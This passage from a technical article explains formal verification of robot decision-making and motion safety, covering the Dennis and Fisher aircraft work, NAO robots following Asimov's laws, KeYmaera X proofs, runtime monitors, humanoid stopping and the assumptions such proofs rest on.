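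This is weaker than a proof that the agent always chooses the best plan. If the low-fuel aircraft had landed among the power lines, its worst violation would have had rank 4. Both of the other sites also involve a violation of rank 4 or 5, so properties of this form would still have held. They rule out choosing a plan whose worst violation is more serious than another plan's, but they don't check how the agent chooses between plans that tie on this measure. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties like these can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

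*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), the journal version of the work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the agent as choosing the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". That qualification matters because if the planner failed to detect the people in the field, that site would have only a violation of rank 2, and the agent would choose it over the road.

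In a later account of this work, Dennis and Fisher describe a check with four landing sites, including an empty field where landing violates no rule. AJPF tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available. Four sites give only 15 combinations of at least one site, so a person could check them by hand. Automating the check is useful because somebody can repeat it whenever the policy or the program changes.

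Another example from the 2013 paper shows why the property should not come from the program. An unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft lowest (1) and a collision with the manned one highest (4), so the agent turns left. But the program listing has the four numbers in reverse, so an agent using them would treat damage to itself as the worst outcome and continue towards the manned aircraft. A model checker would catch this if the property came from the text, but a property copied from the program would contain the same mistake and the check would pass.

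### Two people and a hole

Dennis and colleagues turned next to the consequence engine, which simulates each action available to the robot and rules out the more harmful ones. A model checker like AJPF can't explore the infinitely many positions in a physical arena, so they rebuilt the engine in Java and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the middle, and the robot and two simulated people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

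Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They then added two signals for the checker to use, one meaning that a person was in danger and the other that there was a safe path to that person. With these, they proved that neither of the two people ever fell in if the robot believed that person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

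They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. It found that the first person never fell into the hole and that the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

The theorem and the probability are both correct. The robot always moved first to the far corner, because that was the safe square closest to its goal. The hole was then between the robot and the second person. Whenever that person was in danger, the robot had no safe path, so the theorem didn't apply. The engine evaluated only one action ahead, so it couldn't detect that moving to the corner would make a later rescue impossible. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing at random between comparable squares would have changed the result.

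The 72% figure is therefore very weak evidence about real robots, which can't jump across an arena in one step as the simulated one could. The grid is more useful as a warning about conditional guarantees. The guarantee "the robot rescues anyone it can safely reach" is weaker than it sounds, because a robot can satisfy it by putting itself where it can't reach anyone.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four possible outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF checked them all and proved that the engine selects an action that drops a person into the hole only if every other action would do the same. It selects an action that drops the robot into the hole only if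 every other action would put the robot or a person in the hole or a person in a collision.

These results confirm the intended priorities, but only when each kind of outcome happens at most once per action. The engine adds up the scores for everyone of the same type to account for how many people an action would harm. Winfield and colleagues suggested scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, so bumping into three people would total 12. The engine would let one person fall into the hole to avoid three low-speed collisions. A check in which several people could suffer the same outcome would have exposed this.

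### Asimov's laws on a real robot

AJPF checked a Java reconstruction of the engine, not the Python program that had controlled the e-pucks. To link the verified model more closely to a working robot, Bremner and colleagues wrote BDIPython, a library that lets programmers express an agent's decisions as rules in ordinary Python. They also wrote software that automatically converts those rules into a form AJPF can check.

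Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the rules. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, it must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. They chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but recognise that the laws are a poor ethical code. For example, the laws don't settle what a robot should do if two people are in danger and it can save only one.

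The layer simulates each task that the robot's controller proposes. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept them. The decision module then compares each pair of tasks in this order:

1. It prefers the task that keeps the person further from danger.
2. If there is no important difference, it prefers the one that better follows an order.
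3. If they are still level, it prefers the one that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. As a last resort, it uses a practical measure. When the person is close to danger, it prefers a shorter walk, which reduces the chance of the robot falling over. Otherwise it prefers the task that leaves more time to wait at the interception point.

"No important difference" depends on thresholds. In most of the trials, two tasks counted as equally safe for the person if both kept them at least 1.5 metres from the danger. These thresholds are part of the robot's ethics, since a large threshold for the robot's own safety would make it more likely to protect itself.

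The trials used two NAO humanoids in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with one robot standing in for a human. A dangerous object (A) and a safe one (B) were on the far side.

| Trial | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The stand-in stays still and the robot's goal is A | The robot goes to B |
| Obedience | The stand-in orders the robot to go to A | The robot goes to A |
| Rescue | The stand-in walks towards A and the robot's goal is B | The robot intercepts the stand-in, then goes to B |
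| Rescue against orders | The stand-in walks towards A after ordering the robot there | The robot intercepts the stand-in, then goes to A |
| Rescue with the practical measures | As in the rescue trial | The robot intercepts the stand-in closer to A |

The first four trials left out the practical measures. In the ordinary rescue, the robot misjudged how long its movements would take and approached the stand-in from the side, but still stopped it in time. When waiting time counted, the robot chose a later interception point and met the stand-in directly on its path. This interception was better, but Bremner and colleagues had also reduced the danger threshold to one metre, so the new rule may not explain the whole difference.

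The trials took place under easy conditions. The stand-in walked at about two centimetres a second, roughly a seventieth of a person's normal speed, and the robot re-evaluated its choice about once a second. Four overhead cameras tracked everything. The paper reports one representative run of each trial. The trials show that the layer can control a physical robot, but not that it could stop a person walking at normal speed.

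### From two tasks to three

Five trials cover five situations, so Bremner and colleagues used AJPF to check the decision module for every possible comparison between tasks. They stated one property for each law:

- **Human safety:** if the module selects task 1, then task 2 is not significantly safer for the person.
- **Obedience:** if it selects task 1 although task 2 follows the order better, then task 1 is safer for the person.
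- **Self-preservation:** if it selects task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, then task 1 is safer for the person or follows the order better.

(The formulas in the paper don't all match these descriptions. One symbol has to mean "better than" for the obedience formula to be right and "worse than" for the human-safety formula, so the descriptions in words are probably the better guide to what the team proved.)

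With two tasks to choose from, AJPF verified each property in less than a minute. With three, it was still running after a week, and the team stopped it.

A simplified count shows why. When the module compares two tasks, each of the three laws has three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or there is no important difference. The practical measure has only two results because the team assumed it never produces a tie. One pair of tasks gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. (The aircraft study also had 54 states, but this is a coincidence.) Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 54³ = 157,464 combinations. Four tasks form six pairs, which gives about 25 billion. The actual models for two and three tasks have more states than this because the program goes through several steps for each combination.

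Many of the combinations are impossible. For example, the stand-in environment could report that task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1, which can't happen if the module is comparing distances. All three properties describe what must be true if the module selects a task, so a module that never selected anything would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore tried to prove that the module eventually selects one of the three tasks. AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which the comparisons form a circle, so no task beats all the others and the module selects nothing.

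The team then restricted the environment to comparisons that don't go round in circles. In the simplified count, each law has 27 combinations of results for three tasks, but only 13 of them are consistent rankings. The practical measure has six consistent rankings out of eight. This leaves 13 × 13 × 13 × 6 = 13,182 combinations, about a twelfth of the original number. With the restrictions in place, AJPF finished:

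| Property | Two tasks | Three tasks, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Obedience | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Self-preservation | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

AJPF also proved, in about three days, that the module always eventually selects a task. The assumptions seem reasonable for measurements of distance and time, and a runtime monitor could check them while the robot works. But they also exclude ties on the practical measure. If two otherwise equal tasks required walks of the same length, neither would rank higher, and the module could again select nothing.

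A more serious limitation is that the check covered three tasks, while the module compared five in the rescue trials (the two objects and the three interception points). Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner generates three, but the layer adds these to the two it already has. By the simplified count, five tasks can be ranked consistently in about 19 billion ways, well over a million times as many as for three. If the running time grew in proportion, the check would take about ten thousand years on the team's computer.

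A faster computer would help only slightly with growth like that. The checking was slow partly because the team used AJPF, which is designed to run real Java programs. They ran it on a translation of Python rules, so even the slow check didn't give them a proof about the program that actually controlled the robot. They suggest building a similar checker for Python.

### Faster checks of simpler models

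Some later results look much more scalable. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) combine deontic logic with model checking. They label an unmanned aircraft's actions on the ground as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, the aircraft may be forbidden to turn right after 100 feet because an obstacle is in the way. Software builds a model of all possible moves and then removes the forbidden ones. The model checker NuSMV then checks properties of the remaining model, such as whether the aircraft can eventually take off.

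Ghosh and Smith tried six questions on airports with between three and 40 obstacles. Every answer took between 41 and 116 milliseconds. The time for the take-off question rose only from 60 milliseconds with three obstacles to 74 milliseconds with 40.

These times aren't comparable with the 64 hours for the NAO robots. Each new obstacle adds one more sequence of moves to the model, so the model grows steadily instead of multiplying. The questions are also much easier. Most are in a form of temporal logic that can express whether *some* path has a property, so one safe route to take-off is enough for a "yes", even if the aircraft's software would choose a different route. Another question is whether the aircraft is stopped at some point on some path, which must be true because it starts out stopped. The method quickly shows whether the rules leave the aircraft a permissible route, but it doesn't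 verify an agent that weighs one violation against another.

In a 2026 follow-up, Ghosh and Smith extended the method to changing surroundings and several agents and tested it on an autonomous drone, according to Drechsler and Plump. Drechsler and Plump also describe a 2025 study in which Priya and Rao combined deontic and temporal logic and used automated theorem proving. The study's examples were loan decisions and COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, so we can't yet conclude much about robots from it.

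*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends verification to agents that learn their behaviour from rewards and therefore have no written plans to inspect. It introduces a deontic logic based on expected outcomes, an algorithm that checks whether the agent has the right obligations, and another that modifies its behaviour if it doesn't. This could matter more in the long run than faster checks of BDI agents, because so many new robots learn their behaviour.

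Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, address a gap in the aircraft work, which assumed that the agent is in only one context at a time. Their system, Juno, stores a default set of values and a list of changes that apply under stated conditions. In their example of a smart home, keeping the residents safe is worth 50 and letting them see is worth 10, but at night letting them see is worth nothing. Contexts that can overlap can't give the same thing different values. Model checking can then establish that every context respects the most important values, for instance that none reduces the value of safety. This is useful if the residents can add their own contexts, because they might not notice that a change meant to save electricity also affects what happens in a fire.

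None of these projects reports exhaustively checking an ethical layer that weighs more options at once than the NAO robots' module did. Dennis and colleagues left the question of scale open in 2013, and Drechsler and Plump did the same for their own approach in 2026.

For layers that simply rank options, though, theorem proving may avoid the problem. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, takes an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules, and derives from it a set of properties to prove about an agent's behaviour. A proof of this kind doesn't have to list the states. For the NAO robots' human-safety property, it takes only a few lines:

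1. Suppose the module selects task x. Its rule requires x to beat every other available task y.
2. There are four ways for x to beat y. Either x is better for the person, or the two are level on that measure and x wins on a later one.
3. In all four cases, y is not better for the person than x. Since y could be any of the other tasks, no available task is better for the person than the one selected.

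The same argument works for any number of tasks, and similar ones work for obedience and self-preservation. It doesn't show that the module always selects something, which still requires the assumptions about circles and ties. It also covers only the rule as written, so an engineer would have to prove separately that the program implements the rule correctly. This extra work used to be a strong reason to prefer an automatic model checker, even a slow one. But AI agents can now write long proofs about real code at low cost, so proving the general result is probably easier than waiting three days for an answer about three tasks.

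## Proving that the robot's motion stays within safe limits

A robot that correctly decides to brake can still run somebody over. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at two metres per second when it detects a worker four metres ahead and brakes at once, as its verified rules require. If its load is so heavy that braking slows it by only 0.4 metres per second each second, it needs five metres to stop and hits the worker at about 0.9 metres per second. The proof about its ethical layer still holds, because the robot never intended to drive on while it believed a worker was ahead. To protect the worker, engineers also have to prove properties of the robot's motion.

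### Decisions and motion in one model

Because speed and distance can take infinitely many values, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used theorem proving instead of model checking. They modelled a wheeled robot as a hybrid system in differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a program's choices and the motion that follows from them. In simplified form, the model is:

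((brake ∪ stay ∪ drive); move)\*

The symbol ∪ means that the robot may take any of the available options, so a proof has to cover all three. The robot may always brake with full force, it may stay where it is if it has already stopped, and it may accelerate only if a safety condition holds. "Move" stands for the differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a, which mean that the speed v is the rate of change of the position x, and the acceleration a is the rate of change of the speed. The robot moves for at most ε seconds before its software decides again. The star means that the whole cycle can repeat any number of times.

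The logic has two operators for stating what such a program achieves. [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that it is true after at least one. A run may break off at any instant, so a statement about every run covers every moment of the journey. The claim to prove is then:

start → [robot](distance to obstacle > 0)

The full model is two-dimensional, and the robot drives forward along arcs. The model represents the robot as a point and enlarges the obstacles to compensate. It uses an arbitrary obstacle instead of finding the nearest one, so the proof holds for all obstacles. The braking force, acceleration and reaction time remain symbols, so one proof covers every robot whose motion fits the equations.

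### How much room the robot needs

The safety condition for driving comes from the worst case, in which the robot is moving at speed v, accelerates at A for the full ε seconds before its software can change the acceleration, and then brakes at b.

1. While accelerating, it travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε.
2. Braking from a speed u takes u/b seconds at an average speed of u/2, which is a distance of u²/2b. Here that is (v + Aε)²/2b.
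3. Multiplying out the square gives v²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).
4. Adding the distance from the first step gives the total:

D = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

This matches the condition that Mitsch and colleagues verified. For a robot that is moving at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds, the first term is 0.25 metres and the second is about 0.16 metres (1.5 × 0.105). The robot may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 0.41 metres away.

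The model is based on the dynamic window algorithm, an obstacle-avoidance method from 1997. That method's rule for safe speeds contained only the first term and ignored the reaction time, so in this example it would have left the robot up to 16 centimetres too little room to stop. The verified rule is slightly too cautious. To keep the arithmetic simple, it measures distance along whichever of two perpendicular axes gives the larger number, so an obstacle on the diagonal has to be 58 centimetres away.

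The formula covers one cycle, but the robot has to be safe over any number of them. For this the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every cycle preserves. The invariant here is that the robot always has room to stop, or d > v²/2b, where d is the distance to the obstacle. On a straight line, it is possible to check this by hand:

- **Start:** the robot is at rest some way from the obstacle, so v²/2b is zero and d is larger.
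- **Brake:** after t seconds, d has shrunk by vt − bt²/2, and the stopping distance has shrunk by exactly the same amount.
- **Stay:** nothing changes.
- **Drive:** the robot accelerates only if d > D, which leaves enough room to brake afterwards.

Since v²/2b is never negative, d is always greater than zero and the robot never touches the obstacle. Curved paths are harder to verify, partly because sines and cosines lead to arithmetic that no procedure can always decide. Mitsch and colleagues avoided this arithmetic by proving bounds on the motion, such as a square that the robot can't leave within a given time. They supplied 71 steps of guidance, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X expanded these into 30,355 small steps in 89 seconds. Their longest safety proof took about 17 minutes.

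A failed proof can be useful too. Kouskoulas and colleagues analysed a simplified form of a surgical robot. Another version of that robot pushed back against the surgeon's hand near the boundary. According to Symbolaris' *Case Study*, researchers proved that this version's algorithm was unsafe in general and worked out exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement and proved it safe for all inputs.

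### Who is to blame for a collision?

"Never collide" is too much to ask of a robot among people, because somebody can always walk into it while it is parked in a corner. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, argue that proofs about moving obstacles therefore have to define who is responsible for a collision. The ground-robot paper has several definitions, of which three matter most here:

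- **Static safety:** the robot never touches a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** the robot is at rest before any contact, so a collision can happen only if something moves into it.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also stops far enough away for the other party to stop.

For passive safety, the robot must allow for somebody walking straight towards it at up to V metres a second until it has stopped. This adds V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) to the distance, which is 1.04 metres when V is 1.6 m/s, a walking speed used in safety standards. Measurement errors and weak brakes increase the distance further. The table applies the verified formulas to the same robot. Each row after the second takes the second row's case and adds one complication.

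| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0.41 m |
| Person walking at up to 1.6 m/s | 1.45 m |
| Robot knows its own position only to within 10 cm | 1.55 m |
| Robot knows its own speed only to within 0.1 m/s | 1.60 m |
| Slippery floor may halve the braking force | 2.63 m |
| Person is pushing a trolley and needs room to stop it | 3.53 m |

(The last row assumes that the person takes half a second to react and the trolley slows by 1 m/s².)

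Calculating these distances is safer than looking them up. An appendix to the paper lists example distances for moving obstacles, but they are the same as those for stationary ones. For a robot with a speed of 1 m/s, acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the appendix gives 0.61 metres when obstacles can move at 1 m/s, while the formula gives 1.70 metres. KeYmaera X checked the formula, but no prover checked the table.

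Large safety distances slow a robot down. The robot in the appendix could pass through a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moved, but at only 0.12 m/s if obstacles could move at 1 m/s. To rule out a robot that is safe only because it never moves, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that the robot can reach a waypoint on an empty lane, and that it can get across a junction if the crossing traffic never stops there.

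The definitions also contain ethical judgements. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer point out that a robot that darts in front of a train and stops is passively safe. So is one that halts just in front of somebody on crutches. Passive friendly safety is clearly better for a care robot, but its designers have to decide how quickly a frail person should have to react.

### Turning the proof into a brake

The proof applies to a real robot only if its software makes choices that the model allows, and most navigation software is too complicated for anyone to prove this directly. Mitsch and colleagues instead use a method called ModelPlex to derive a runtime monitor from the model. A runtime monitor is software that watches a working system and reacts when a stated condition is broken. This one checks each decision the navigation software makes. It accepts braking at any time, staying put if the speed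 is zero, and accelerating if the distance is large enough. It also checks that no obstacle has moved faster than V. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action, such as braking.

Suppose the example robot is moving at 1 m/s with a person 1.40 metres away, and its navigation software sends a command to speed up. The condition requires 1.45 metres, so the monitor brakes. The robot stops within half a second, after travelling 25 centimetres. The person walks at most 80 centimetres in that time, so at least 35 centimetres remain between them. The monitor has to act this early because if it waited until the gap was 1.05 metres, the robot would have to brake immediately, with no margin for delay.

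In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) examined how well such a model can fit full-scale driving software. The study covers the part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, that steers a car along a planned path. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified car stays close to its path and can reach its next target point at about the right speed. Software then checked whether recordings of simulated drives around Shinjuku in Tokyo, divided into thousands of short stretches, met the proof's conditions.

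With tolerances of 20 centimetres and 0.8 m/s, the car met every condition and reached its target in 84% of stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more realistic one. Whenever it met every condition, it reached the target. That is good evidence that the model is sound, but in about a sixth to a quarter of stretches the car broke a condition at some point, so the proof didn't apply. The checks also ran after the drives, so they couldn't have triggered the brakes. The theorem is about following a path, so it protects a pedestrian only if the path avoids them.

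The navigation software can be a neural network, and it can be used without anyone analyzing its internals as long as a verified component checks its output. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) concerns a car controlled by a neural network, and Ishii describes the work as using ModelPlex to produce a safeguard for it.

### Joining the two proofs

The proofs about the aircraft and the NAO robots stop at the decision. They treat "brake" or "go to B" as a single step that works as intended. A motion proof has the opposite gap, since it covers what happens after a command but not whether the command was the right one. To join them, engineers have to show that each proof guarantees what the other assumes. For the warehouse robot, this could look as follows:

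| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Decision proof | "Worker ahead" becomes true while there is still room to stop, and braking works | The robot brakes whenever it believes that a worker is ahead |
| Motion proof | The command to brake arrives within ε seconds | The robot is at rest before any contact |

This argument would be circular if each guarantee depended on the other at the same moment. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer make a similar point about traffic rules, where road users' assumptions about each other have to be "acyclic and mutually consistent". The robot can avoid circularity by starting at rest, where both guarantees hold. In each later cycle, each proof relies only on what the other established in the cycle before.

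The two proofs must also use compatible distances. The warehouse robot's designers defined "worker ahead" as a person less than four metres away. At 2 m/s, with the example robot's brakes and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 3.15 metres to stop for somebody walking towards it, so four metres is enough. But if the command to brake has to wait for a consequence engine like Winfield's, which re-evaluates its options every half second, the robot needs 5.49 metres. Both proofs could be correct in isolation and the robot could still hit the worker, because the distance in the definition is shorter than the distance the robot needs to stop.

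The simplest remedy is to let the motion monitor brake without input from the ethical layer. Mitsch and colleagues describe their safety condition as a "safety net" underneath any control algorithm, which can choose among the options the condition allows. The ethical layer can then take half a second to reach a decision, and the robot will slow down if it has to wait.

However, this lets the monitor override the ethical layer, and sometimes braking is the wrong thing to do. A monitor that enforced passive safety would stop Winfield's robot from bumping into a person to keep them from falling into a hole. A robot meant to rescue people by touching them needs a motion proof that allows gentle contact.

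### Arms that may touch people

Research on robot arms has gone furthest with this, since an arm can't hand somebody a cup from a metre and a half away. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a system called SARA shield that limits how hard an arm can hit. In every control cycle, it does the following:

1. It plans the next short movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre.
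2. It calculates every position that the arm and each part of the person's body could reach in that time, assuming that no body part moves faster than a set speed, such as 1.6 m/s.
3. If they could touch, it checks whether the arm's kinetic energy would be below the pain and injury limits for that part of the body.
4. If they can't touch, or the energy is low enough, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

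The second step is called reachability analysis. The overall argument is the same as for the wheeled robot, because the arm starts at rest and always has a verified way of stopping. The contact limit depends heavily on whether the arm could trap the person against something. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher when the person could move away freely. SARA shield therefore checks whether the arm could clamp the person, and applies the stricter limit only where it could. In experiments with SARA shield, the arm stayed within the contact limits and worked significantly faster than under earlier methods.

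A robot arm's elbow can also hit somebody, even if the hand is nowhere near them. Planners usually describe a movement as a series of positions and check each one for collisions, which misses any collisions in between. *LARC* (2026) calculates bounds on where every link of the arm can be between those positions. It divides the movement more finely only where the arm passes close to an obstacle. The paper compares this method with others on 160 simulated movements.

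Physical tests have been small so far. In *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026), a robot verified the motion of its whole arm before reaching for an object among clutter, and again before pressing a lift button. It succeeded in the one reported trial of each task. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) added a filter to a Franka arm that had learned by imitation to pour, shelve a bottle and lay down a plate. The filter corrects the arm's velocity at every control step to avoid a moving ball, without retraining. But it checks only the hand's position, so it doesn't rule out a collision with the elbow. The test also relied on motion-capture cameras to locate the ball.

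Most arms lack even this kind of guarantee. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a popular approach in which the planner adds a penalty for getting close to obstacles. This discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out, because the planner can still select a motion with a high penalty if every alternative scores worse.

Reachability analysis is also only as reliable as the program that does the calculation. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) reduces this dependence by converting a certificate from the calculation into a proof that KeYmaera X can check. A bug in the conversion program would lead to a rejected proof rather than a false guarantee. One of the paper's test problems has seven variables, but a typical robot arm needs a position and a speed variable for each of its seven joints.

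### Why a humanoid can't simply cut the power

All of these proofs assume that the robot becomes safe by stopping. A wheeled robot or a fixed arm with suitable brakes stays stopped without power or software. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it was stopping to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops and while it stands still, so its emergency stop depends on complicated software continuing to work.

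Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured the problem on a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a partly enclosed workspace. If somebody broke a light beam across the open side, a safety controller sent the robot a radio command to halt. A conventional machine would instead cut its own power with a pair of switches. In Siemens's reference design, the switches fail dangerously about once in 700 million hours, but nobody has a comparable figure for the humanoid's balancing software.

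The humanoid also takes longer to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds from the broken beam to standstill, including up to one second for the robot's own movement. This assumes the radio delay they measured. If the delay reached the link's timeout, stopping would take nearly 1.3 seconds, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover two metres. The researchers interrupted communication in 12 trials, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in one stop out of five.

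Braking harder doesn't necessarily help a legged robot, because a sudden halt can tip it over. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. The invariant for a wheeled robot, that it always has room to stop, would have to become something like "the robot can always reach a stable stance without falling or hitting anyone".

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate which states satisfy this condition, because they consider an exact calculation impractical. They replayed states of the G1 in a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and recorded whether the robot fell or collided. In a test on five new recordings from the physical robot, the network recognised 94% of the states from which a stop would fail, but would have raised a false alarm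 in 30% of those from which it would succeed.

With a more cautious setting, the network recognised over 99% of dangerous states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this meets the requirements of safety integrity level 2, but this is unconvincing because the percentage depends on which states they tested. When they increased the friction of the simulated floor, the network's recognition of dangerous states fell from 89% to 75%. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, accept that a monitor trained on data doesn't by itself provide an argument that anyone could certify.

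This matters for ethical layers because many of them treat stopping as the safe default. When a humanoid is in mid-step, an instant stop may be the most dangerous option, but an ethical layer that models stopping as harmless would rank it first. For now, a wheeled base is a much better platform for a verified ethical layer, because engineers can prove what happens when it stops.

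## What the proofs assume about sensors, people and running software

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers have proved that it brakes whenever it believes a worker is ahead, and that braking brings it to rest before any contact. The combined theorem has this form, where ∧ means "and":

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄ ∧ A₅ → safe

Each A is an assumption of the proof. If any of them is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees anyone's safety.

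| Assumption | How it could fail in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The sensors report the truth | A worker crouches behind a pallet and the scanner reports an empty aisle |
| The world model predicts well | There is oil on the floor, so the robot slides further than its model predicts |
| People behave as modelled | A worker runs, but the proof allows only for walking |
| The checked model matches the running code | Engineers verified last month's rules and the robot runs this month's |
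| Nobody has altered the code | A technician disables the braking rule to speed up deliveries |

The theorem also puts a limit on the risk. The kind of accident it rules out can happen only if at least one assumption fails, so

P(accident) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(A₅ fails)

This holds even if the failures are related. Suppose the sensors miss a worker in one encounter in 10,000, and each of the other four assumptions fails in one encounter in a million. The limit is then 1.04 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the sensors, so further proofs about the software would hardly change it.

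Sensor failures are easy to underestimate because a detector's misses are not always independent. A detector that misses somebody in dark clothes against a dark shelf in one camera frame will probably miss them in the next frame too. If a detector missed a person in 1% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing them in ten given frames in a row, a third of a second at 30 frames a second, would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. The chance is much higher when the same conditions cause a miss in every frame.

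The assumptions about people are often crude. Bremner and colleagues call their robot's simulation of a person's actions "a crude form of theory of mind". *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a related experiment in which one NAO humanoid stood in for a human choosing between two buttons and another acted as its assistant. The assistant's simulation assumed that the stand-in was heading for whichever button was closest to its direction of travel, and that it would change course whenever the assistant pointed to the other one. Real people take detours and don't always follow a robot's advice.

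The motion proofs depend on an assumption about how fast people move. The wheeled robot needed 1.45 metres to stop before contact with somebody walking at up to 1.6 m/s. For somebody running at 3 m/s, the same formula gives 2.36 metres. A robot that keeps the shorter distance could still be moving when the runner reaches it, even if its software and proof have no faults.

### Can logic prove anything about a physical machine?

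Computer scientists and philosophers argued about assumptions like these long before anyone tried to verify an ethical robot. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, taught it, applied it and looked for mistakes, not because somebody has derived it step by step from axioms. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also thought a real program's specification would be about as long and messy as the program itself.

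Proof checkers have answered the part of this objection about dull proofs, but not the part about specifications.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A program can be an abstract object or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Logic applies fully to the abstract object, because the rules of an abstract machine are true by definition. Whether a particular chip follows those rules is a question about cause and effect, which people can answer only by observation. Fetzer concluded that, even in theory, proof could never be a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform on a real machine.

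An engineer can prove that the warehouse robot's program issues the command "brake" whenever "worker ahead" is true, but no logical argument can show that the signal reaches the brake or that the pads grip.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn Fetzer's article and criticise the editors for publishing it. Defenders of verification mainly replied that he had refuted a claim that serious researchers didn't make. They said these researchers proved things about a mathematical model of the program and the machine, as a structural engineer calculates the load on a model of a bridge. The logician Jon Barwise similarly treated program proofs as applied mathematics, which is useful as long as nobody confuses the model with the thing it describes.

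Fetzer was right about the logic, and his critics mostly accepted it but disagreed about how much it mattered. Engineers can narrow the gap between the proof and the physical machine by verifying more of the system, including the compiler (which translates a program into machine instructions) and the processor's design. They can't close it, and it is wider for a robot than for an ordinary computer because a robot's safety also depends on brakes, floors and cameras.

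### Faults in verified software

Whether the gap matters in practice is something people can measure. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested it and simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

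| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checked a condition that was already certain to be true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive because the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the equivalent protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems had far more features and users.

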